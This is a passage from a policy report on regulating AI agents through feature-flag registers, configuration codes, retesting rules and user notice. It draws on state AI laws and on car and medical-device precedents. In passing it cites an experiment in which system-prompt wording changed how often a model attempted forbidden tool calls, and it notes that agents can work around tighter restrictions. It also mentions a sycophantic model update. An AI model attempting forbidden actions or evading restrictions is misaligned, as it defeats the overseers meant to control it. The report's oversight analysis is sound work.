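New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amendments aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act's definition of "deploy" is the same as California's, including the exclusion for evaluation (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The act likewise requires a report for a "substantially modified" model and lets large developers explain how they apply the term (Public.Law,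 *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*).

New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also register with a new state office. According to the bill published by the New York State Senate, they must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no information about its products. The office can decide what else the form must contain, and it can consider new reporting requirements without another law.

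New York is preparing to enforce the act. It opened registration on November 10, 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

No federal statute displaces these state laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge overly burdensome state AI laws (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. A draft House bill would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. Congress had passed no general rules for private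 AI systems as of November 4 (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026). Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

### Applying the laws to the four cases

The middle column of this table is for a high-risk product to which the high-risk rules apply. The last column is for a developer whose model is above the 10²⁶ threshold.

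| Case | EU Code of Practice | AI Act's high-risk rules | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shorter plans for 1% of users | Probably no updated report. **Unclear** whether the report must include this arm's prompt | New assessment if the change was unplanned and weakens human oversight. **Unclear** whether users must consent | No report, because the weights are the same |
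| B: background agent, switched off | Tests must take account of it if the developer plans or considers using it. An update may be due before the developer turns it on | No new assessment while it is off. Turning it on could require one, unless the developer planned for it | No report while it is off. **Unclear** whether turning it on can "substantially modify" the model |
| C: system prompt for staff only | **Unclear**: the report covers versions in use, and "use" includes the developer's own | **Unclear** how far the rules cover a version that only staff use | No public report, because staff are probably not a "third party". Summary to the state if the developer assessed catastrophic risk from internal use |
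| D: fine-tuned model for 5,000 users | Update before release if the training materially changes the model and undermines the case for accepting its risks | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | **Unclear**: depends on the developer's own test for "substantially modified" and on whether an experiment on customers counts as evaluation |

The high-risk rules deal with Case A best because they require human oversight, which shorter plans could weaken. The Code also lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk, but a developer would rarely have reason to think that a few missing lines in a coding plan had undermined its safety case on bioweapons or cyberattacks.

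On the reading most favourable to developers, a model is only its weights, so neither state law would require a public report in Cases A, B or C. SB 53 gives this reading some support. Its list of what counts toward a model's training includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that a modification is a kind of training. In Case D, the developer would call the test an evaluation or argue that a little fine-tuning is not substantial. Under the Code, the developer would conclude that none of the four changes materially affects systemic risk.

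The strictest reading relies instead on both states' definition of an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the scaffold and the tools. Turning on the background agent would then be a substantial modification. The 5,000 users in Case D would be third parties using the model, so the developer would have to provide a report before the test began. Under the Code, the Model Report would have to describe every arm as a version of the model, and the developer would need a new risk assessment before turning on the background agent or serving the fine-tuned model.

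Which reading is stronger depends on the case. For a change of prompt, the favourable reading of the state laws is more convincing, because both laws define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, and changing a prompt involves no training. For Case D, the argument that customers are using the model rather than evaluating it is stronger. For Case B, the strict reading of the Code is stronger because Measure 7.6 expressly mentions additional tools and new integrations.

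### When the change lies outside the model

Rules that apply to the model can require a report for a minor change but not for a major one. In the *Mind the GAP* experiment described earlier, a few sentences at the end of the system prompt greatly changed how often GPT-5.2 attempted forbidden tool calls. Under the reading of SB 53 that developers would prefer, a developer that rewrote those sentences would not have changed the model. If it fine-tuned the model to write better poetry, it would at least have to consider whether the change was substantial.

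The same gap can affect the catastrophic risks that SB 53 is meant to cover. For example, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 without needing new weights. SB 53 would not clearly require a new transparency report for such a change. The Code covers such changes better because it counts a model with different safeguards as a different version. Anthropic would have to update its Model Report before loosening the filter if the change materially undermined its safety case. Outsiders could not easily check whether Anthropic had updated the report, since the full version goes only to the AI Office.

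The state laws also apply only to companies that train frontier models. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model controls the system prompt, the tools and the flags, but neither law requires it to publish a transparency report. The company that trained the model must publish one, although it may not know which flags its customer uses. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring the model's developer to consider how others integrate the model into their systems, as far as it knows or can foresee.

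Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India shows how the two gaps could combine. Suppose a developer today gave an unreleased model above the threshold to a partner, mainly so that the partner could evaluate it. Under California law, that would not count as deployment. If the partner then served the model to some of its customers, and had never trained a frontier model, it would not be a frontier developer and would not have to publish a report. On a strict reading, the developer would have deployed the model once it let the partner offer it to customers. But if the partner went ahead without telling the developer, neither company would clearly have broken the duty to publish.

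## What regulators could reasonably require

Most duties in the AI laws concern the model, so a developer can change an agent's permissions or instructions without clearly having to report it. Regulators of cars and medical devices face a similar problem, because software can change how those products behave after the official tests. Their rules cover the whole product, and parts of each set are worth copying, though none would fit an AI agent without changes.

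### Emission controls in cars

A car's software constantly adjusts how the car cleans its exhaust, and may temporarily weaken the cleaning to protect a hot engine part. US rules call such a feature an auxiliary emission control device. It senses conditions such as temperature or speed and turns part of the emission controls on, off, up or down in response.

The US regulation *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* (eCFR) bans "defeat devices", which are auxiliary devices that make a car's emission controls less effective in conditions that are reasonably likely in normal driving. The exceptions include devices that protect the car from damage or accidents, and devices that operate in conditions the official driving tests already include.

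Before selling a car, the manufacturer must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a list of all its auxiliary devices. The list covers what each device senses and controls, why the car needs it, and why it is not a defeat device. If the manufacturer later changes cars in production, it must tell the EPA at the time what it is changing and why, which cars are affected, and how the change affects emissions.

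Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already required carmakers to list and justify every auxiliary device, but Volkswagen left this software off its lists. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

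A disclosure rule therefore needs a check that does not depend on the company's honesty. Under current rules, the EPA can test any vehicle in normal driving conditions if it is investigating a possible defeat device. Manufacturers must also get used cars from owners or lessees, excluding companies they control, and test them as received. For a group of models that sells more than 250,000 a year, they must test at least four cars with at least 10,000 miles and six with at least 50,000. An AI regulator could do the equivalent by testing agents through ordinary accounts that the developer cannot recognise.

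The comparison between vehicle emissions and AI fails on measurement. The EPA measures pollution in grams per mile, but there is no agreed unit for the harm an agent does. Emissions also tend to change smoothly. For carbon monoxide at temperatures between two official tests, the EPA uses a straight line between the two limits as a guideline. Nobody can interpolate this way between an agent's behavior under two system prompts.

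### Planned changes to medical devices

The manufacturer of a medical device generally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change. This is awkward for AI software that the manufacturer expects to retrain regularly. The manufacturer can therefore ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes the plan's three parts:

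- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The manufacturer can then make a listed change without another review if it follows the protocol and the device meets the performance criteria. It records the change in its own quality system. If the change is not in the plan or the device misses a criterion, the ordinary rules apply and the manufacturer will usually need a new review.

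The FDA sees the whole plan, and users may learn about it from the device's labelling. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current guidance also covers labelling. The plan is optional, so manufacturers disclose their intentions because they want to avoid later reviews. Regulators could usefully copy this incentive.

The plans are narrow, though. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that planned changes must generally stay within the device's intended use. The FDA advised manufacturers in a 2024 draft for all kinds of devices to include "only a few, specific modifications", according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*.

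FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) includes skin-lesion software among its examples. Such software performs one task, and its manufacturer can measure its error rate. A general-purpose agent does whatever its users ask, so "intended use" barely limits it. The FDA also decides whether a device may go on sale, whereas general-purpose agents don't need approval before release in the United States or the EU.

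### Software versions in cars

In many countries an authority must approve each new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, extends this type approval to later changes in the vehicle's software. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation is meant to ensure that the software "is and stays compliant" with the approval.

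UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021) requires the manufacturer to document every update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect and the vehicles that will get it. If the manufacturer uses identification numbers for approved software, it must also keep an auditable register of the software versions behind each number, with data such as checksums that reveal any alteration. An inspector can read the number or the software version through the car's diagnostic port. Before a wireless update, the user must be able to find out what it is for and which functions it changes.

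A clause in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* fits hidden experimental modes very well. It requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update adds, alters or enables functions that, in the English wording, were "not present, or enabled" at the time of approval. The manufacturer must then consider whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. Unlike OpenAI's rules for reassessing risk, this clause lets an engineer determine whether functions have changed without first judging whether the change is dangerous.

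The manufacturer keeps most of the records and shows them to the authority on request. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The agency assesses the manufacturer's system for managing updates and interviews staff. The certificate for that system lasts at most three years.

The regulation would not cover every feature flag. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to configuration settings, so a flag changed on a server without a new version might not count. Manufacturers also have to change the identification number only when they need a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same number can run different software. Finally, a car's software is on board, where an inspector can plug in, but much of an agent product runs on servers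 that an inspector cannot plug into.

### Four tests for a new requirement

Except where a source is named, the proposals below are original analysis that adapts these precedents to agent products.

A reasonable requirement would cover changes that could plausibly make harm more likely and leave out most others. Someone other than the developer would be able to check compliance. The burden, including any delay to urgent fixes, would be small compared with the harm the requirement might prevent. It would also protect trade secrets by giving each recipient only the information they need.

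Relevance comes first, because developers create far too many flags for anyone to examine them all. A filter that asked engineers which changes were risky would miss those made only to save time or money, such as Claude Code's shorter plans. The filter should therefore ask what a flag changes, whatever its purpose:

| What the flag changes | Example that counts | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
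| Weights | Sending some requests to a newly fine-tuned model | Moving the same model to another data centre |
| Permissions | Running commands without approval | Rewording the label on the approval button |
| Tools | Adding access to e-mail | Giving an existing tool a new icon |
| Memory | Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | Storing the same records on faster disks |
| Monitoring and filters | Blocking fewer biology requests | Redesigning the staff's dashboard |
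| Instructions and reasoning effort | Adding a line to the system prompt | Correcting a help page that the model never receives |
| What people see when they check the agent's work | Shortening plans or hiding subagents' actions | Changing the colour scheme |

Developers could automate much of this. A program could run the product on the same inputs with the flag off and on, then compare what the model receives, which actions it is allowed to take and what the user sees. Any difference in what the model receives or is allowed to do would count automatically, and a person could judge differences in what the user sees.

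The filter will still miss some relevant changes. A flag may have no effect until a session has been idle for an hour, and a change to nearby code can make an old mode dangerous without altering any flag. The comparison should therefore include idle and resumed sessions, and developers should repeat it for switched-off modes with each code release.

### Naming the tested configuration

The easiest requirement for developers to meet is for the system card to state which configuration each main safety test used. A short table could give the date, model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory, reasoning effort and filters. It should also list the shipped functions that were switched off during the tests. The developer needs this information to run the tests anyway, and Anthropic already publishes some of it.

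Trade secrets are a minor obstacle to disclosure. A developer could write "an unreleased background function was off" without saying what the function does. It could also give evaluators the full system prompt in confidence and publish only a summary.

But the statement goes out of date as soon as the developer changes a relevant flag, and a user cannot tell whether the tested configuration is the one in front of them. A configuration identifier would solve the second problem. It could work as follows:

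1. For each request, the developer's server lists the exact version of the code, the model version, the system prompt, the tools, the permissions, the settings for memory, reasoning effort and filters, and all other safety-relevant flags.
2. It hashes the list together with a secret key. This produces a short code that is always the same for the same configuration.
3. It stores the code in the session log, and adds a new code whenever anything on the list changes.
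4. The user can see the code and include it in a complaint. The system card gives the codes of the configurations that the developer tested.

The secret key protects the developer's plans. Without it, a competitor could guess the possible settings, hash each guess and see which one matched. The list has to include the code version because the same flag values can produce different behavior in different versions, as they did at Knight Capital.

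A 256-bit identifier takes up 32 bytes, so a billion of them would fill 32 gigabytes, a trivial amount for a large developer. The identifier would also have helped Anthropic in spring 2026 by letting it sort complaints about Claude Code by configuration.

Privacy is a reason to leave cosmetic flags out of the list. If a product runs 20 experiments that each split its users in half, only about one user in a million would have any given code covering all of them. Anyone who posted their code with a complaint could later be recognised by it. A code that covers only safety-relevant settings would normally be shared by many people.

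A dishonest developer could log false codes, so an auditor should pick sessions at random and have the developer rebuild each session's configuration. The auditor could then compare the rebuilt product's answers with those from ordinary accounts that have the same code. This would give outsiders a trusted reference for comparing outputs, which they usually lack now.

### A confidential register

An identifier shows that two configurations differ, but not how. To find out how, a regulator needs a register in which the developer describes every safety-relevant flag. The developer should add each entry before the code ships, even if the flag is off for everyone, because it can turn the flag on remotely from then on.

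The following entry is for a hypothetical version of Case A, the test of shorter plans. Several of its fields come from the US notice for changes to cars in production, and the field on earlier tests comes from UN Regulation 156.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and dates | 417. Starts March 3 and ends by April 2 unless renewed |
| Behaviour | Before acting, the agent writes a plan of at most 40 lines. Ordinary plans have no limit |
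| What the flag changes | System prompt; what users see when they check the agent's work |
| Reason | Lower cost and shorter waits |
| Who gets it | A random 1% of paying users. Staff are not included |
| Do earlier tests still cover the product? | Yes for dangerous capabilities. No for whether users catch the agent's mistakes |
| Foreseeable harm | A user approves a plan that leaves out a destructive step |
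| Evidence so far | None of 200 trial plans left out a file deletion, so the true rate is probably below 1.5% |
| Monitoring | Automatic comparison of each approved plan with the agent's actions; staff read 200 sessions a week |
| Condition for stopping | The agent deletes a user's file and the approved plan did not mention it |
| How an evaluator can reproduce it | Set the plan limit to 40 on a test account; configuration code supplied |
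| Notice to users | Message in plan mode, with a button for the full plan |
| Responsible | One named engineer and one named safety reviewer |
| Confidential | Cost figures and the flag's internal name |

Developers will object that they have thousands of flags. If a company created as many as DoorDash, about 2,300 a month, and a tenth passed the filter, it would have 230 entries to complete each month. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 58 hours, or roughly a third of one person's working month. A larger share of flags could pass the filter at a company whose whole business is agents, but the company could fill in most fields automatically from each flag's settings.

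The risk of a leak is a more serious objection, because a register of every developer's unreleased features would be a valuable target. But the regulator doesn't need to hold the registers. Under UN Regulation 156, vehicle manufacturers store the information securely themselves and provide it on request, and authorities must treat trade secrets as confidential. An AI developer could do the same and send the regulator only a daily hash of its register. The hash would reveal nothing about the features, but if the developer later changed an old entry, the register would no longer match the hash.

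Old entries have to remain available for years, and five years seems a sensible minimum. US carmakers must be able to produce most of their certification records for eight years. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, and The New York Times reported the test in June 2024. A developer allowed to delete entries after a year could already have deleted the record by then.

The register could also become paperwork that nobody checks. An auditor who reads only the register can't find flags that the developer left out. The auditor should draw a random sample of flags from the live flag service and the code, then look for each one in the register. If a product has 200 safety-relevant flags and the register omits ten, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one omitted flag. The auditor could also sample user sessions. If 1% of sessions run in an unregistered configuration, a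 random sample of 300 will probably include at least one.

Regulators should also drop any duty that produces no new information. A document on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* proposes ending a requirement to declare every change to a car's software version, because manufacturers already declare the versions elsewhere. AI developers should likewise be able to submit one register entry to several regulators.

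Regulators should penalize a developer more for leaving out a relevant flag than for recording a change that later turns out badly. If candid entries about possible harms drew larger fines than missing entries, the developer's lawyers would advise engineers to write as little as possible.

### Approving changes in advance

A developer that expects to make the same kind of change repeatedly could ask for approval once, as medical device makers can with the FDA's predetermined change control plans. It would submit a plan listing the settings it might use, the test for each, and the result that would rule a setting out. Changes within the plan would then need only a register entry.

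This approach would suit experiments with shorter plans. The developer could list limits of 40, 80 and 120 lines, then test how many known errors people catch in plans of each length. It could use a limit only if people caught nearly as many errors as they did with full plans. Suppose people catch 70% of errors with full plans, and the developer wants to show that a shorter plan lowers this by less than five percentage points. If people do equally well with both lengths, the developer would need about 1,040 independent plan reviews for each length to have an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% significance level. A large company could run that many reviews and reuse the result for every later experiment with the same limits.

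Advance approval is less suitable for a wide range of settings. A developer that tested low and high reasoning effort could not assume that results at medium effort would fall in between, and an approval for "any change to the system prompt" would cover almost anything. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes should apply here too.

Small changes can also add up. If an update can pass while lowering the agent's safety score by two points from the previous version, ten passing updates could lower it by 20. The developer should therefore compare each update with the configuration it originally tested in full. The plan should also cover the combined effect of the changes, as the FDA's impact assessment does.

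No equivalent of the FDA exists to approve these plans for general-purpose agents, and creating one would be a much larger step than requiring a register. An optional plan could still work without formal approval. The developer would file it in advance, and a regulator or an accredited evaluator could object within a fixed period.

### When to test again

Repeating safety tests costs far more than recording a change. If 23 of the 230 monthly entries each required 3,000 runs at DoorDash's cost per cleanup, a developer would spend about $330,000 a month. Over a year, that is 0.8% of revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million threshold, before paying anyone to judge the results. Regulators should therefore set a much higher threshold for requiring new tests than for requiring an entry.

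A threshold based only on the number of users would be easy to evade, since a developer could split one experiment into ten. It would also treat a new colour of plan text and a weaker bioweapons filter alike. It makes more sense to require tests before the first user gets any change that:

- introduces new weights that earlier tests do not cover;
- lets the agent do something irreversible without approval;
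- lets the agent start tasks that nobody requested;
- weakens a filter or monitor on which the developer's safety case relies.

Other safety-relevant changes could start on a small scale, where live use may reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. The developer would have to test them before they reached 5% of users or had run for 30 days, counting all experiments with the same change together. Both figures are judgement calls, and a regulator should revise them once it can tell from the registers how often small experiments go wrong.

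The tests should match the change. A developer that adds an e-mail tool should test whether the agent leaks private documents, but probably doesn't need to repeat a full set of biology questions. This keeps the cost down, but gives the developer some room to choose tests it expects to pass. The developer should therefore name the tests in the register entry before anyone runs them.

Developers could reasonably object that such a rule would delay urgent fixes. If an agent is deleting files, its developer should be able to switch the feature off without waiting for 3,000 test runs. US carmakers notify the EPA of a production change when they make it, and the same timing would suit emergencies. A developer could immediately turn off a feature, tighten a filter or return to a tested configuration, then complete the register entry within three days.

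The exception should expire after two weeks unless the developer has tested the result. An emergency setting can cause new problems, as one did at Knight Capital, and tighter restrictions can lead an agent to work around them.

### Telling users and letting them refuse

For routine experiments, it would be enough to give users a permanent setting that explains that experiments take place and lets them opt out of all of them. Users don't need a message about every edit to the system prompt. Most would stop reading the messages, and some would miss one that mattered.

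Regulators could reasonably require a specific notice when an experiment changes what the agent may do without asking, what it remembers about the user, or what the user sees when checking its work. The notice should appear before the change takes effect and describe it in a sentence or two, much as UN Regulation 156 requires for wireless updates. The user should be able to keep the ordinary version throughout the experiment.

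Disclosure will weaken some experiments, because people who know that their plans are shorter may read them more carefully and catch more mistakes than they would after an unannounced release. The developer can reduce this problem by showing both groups the same message: "Plan length may vary this month. You can always ask for the full plan." Both groups may then be more alert than usual, but the difference between them still comes from the length of the plans.

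If some people leave before the developer assigns users to groups, the comparison is still fair, but the result applies only to those who stayed. Suppose 10% leave. If the change makes the agent two points safer for the remaining 90% but would make it ten points less safe for those who left, the average benefit across everyone would be only 0.8 points. The developer should report how many people left and whether they used the product differently. If even a general message would ruin the experiment, the developer can recruit volunteers who agree to learn the details afterwards.

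Users who opt out of experiments must still receive security fixes. They should not be able to keep the old version forever, since the developer would have to maintain and test another flag for every permanent exception. Once the developer has tested a change and made it standard, the opt-out can end, unless the change removes a protection that users had relied on.

Outsiders can check this requirement more easily than the others, because the notice and the opt-out setting are visible. It is harder to check that the setting works, but the configuration code would help. After a user opts out, their code should match the one the developer publishes for the ordinary version with the same settings.

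### The requirements in the four cases

In every case, the session log would contain the configuration code and the system card would state what the developer had tested. The other requirements would apply as follows:

| Case | Register | Testing | Notice and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shorter plans for 1% of users | Entry before the experiment starts | Test whether people still catch errors, before the change reaches 5% of users or has run for 30 days | Message in plan mode, with the full plan available |
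| B: background agent, switched off | Entry before the code ships | Test what it does unprompted, before the first user gets it | None while it is off; then a clear notice and a way to refuse |
| C: system prompt for staff only | Entry if staff use the released product | Run the main safety tests with the customers' prompt too | Tell staff; customers need no notice |
| D: fine-tuned model for 5,000 users | Entry with the new model version | Test capabilities and behaviour before the first user gets it, unless an approved plan covers the training | Notice that the model is experimental, with a way back to the old one |

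Case A would become slightly slower and more expensive, but the developer could still run it. The rule would mainly force someone to ask whether users still catch the agent's mistakes.

Advance approval could save the most work in Case D. A developer that fine-tunes its model every week could file a plan that limits the kind of training data and sets the results each new version must reach. The choice of results matters because a plan that left out sycophancy, as OpenAI's launch evaluations did, would have allowed the GPT-4o update.

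The company that controls the flag should have to register it, even if another company trained the model. This would cover a business that builds an agent on someone else's model, and a partner that serves an unreleased model to some of its customers. The model's developer would have to tell the company controlling the flag when the model changed. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, UN Regulation 155, the companion rule on cybersecurity, similarly makes carmakers responsible for managing the risks their suppliers introduce.

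Small companies would need lighter rules. Under US emissions law, testing customers' cars is voluntary for manufacturers that sell no more than 5,000 vehicles a year. Similarly, a start-up with a few hundred users could keep a register and log configuration codes but be exempt from regular audits. But an agent that can move money or run commands on a hospital's computers can do serious harm with very few users, so the exemption should depend on what the agent can do as well as on the company's size.
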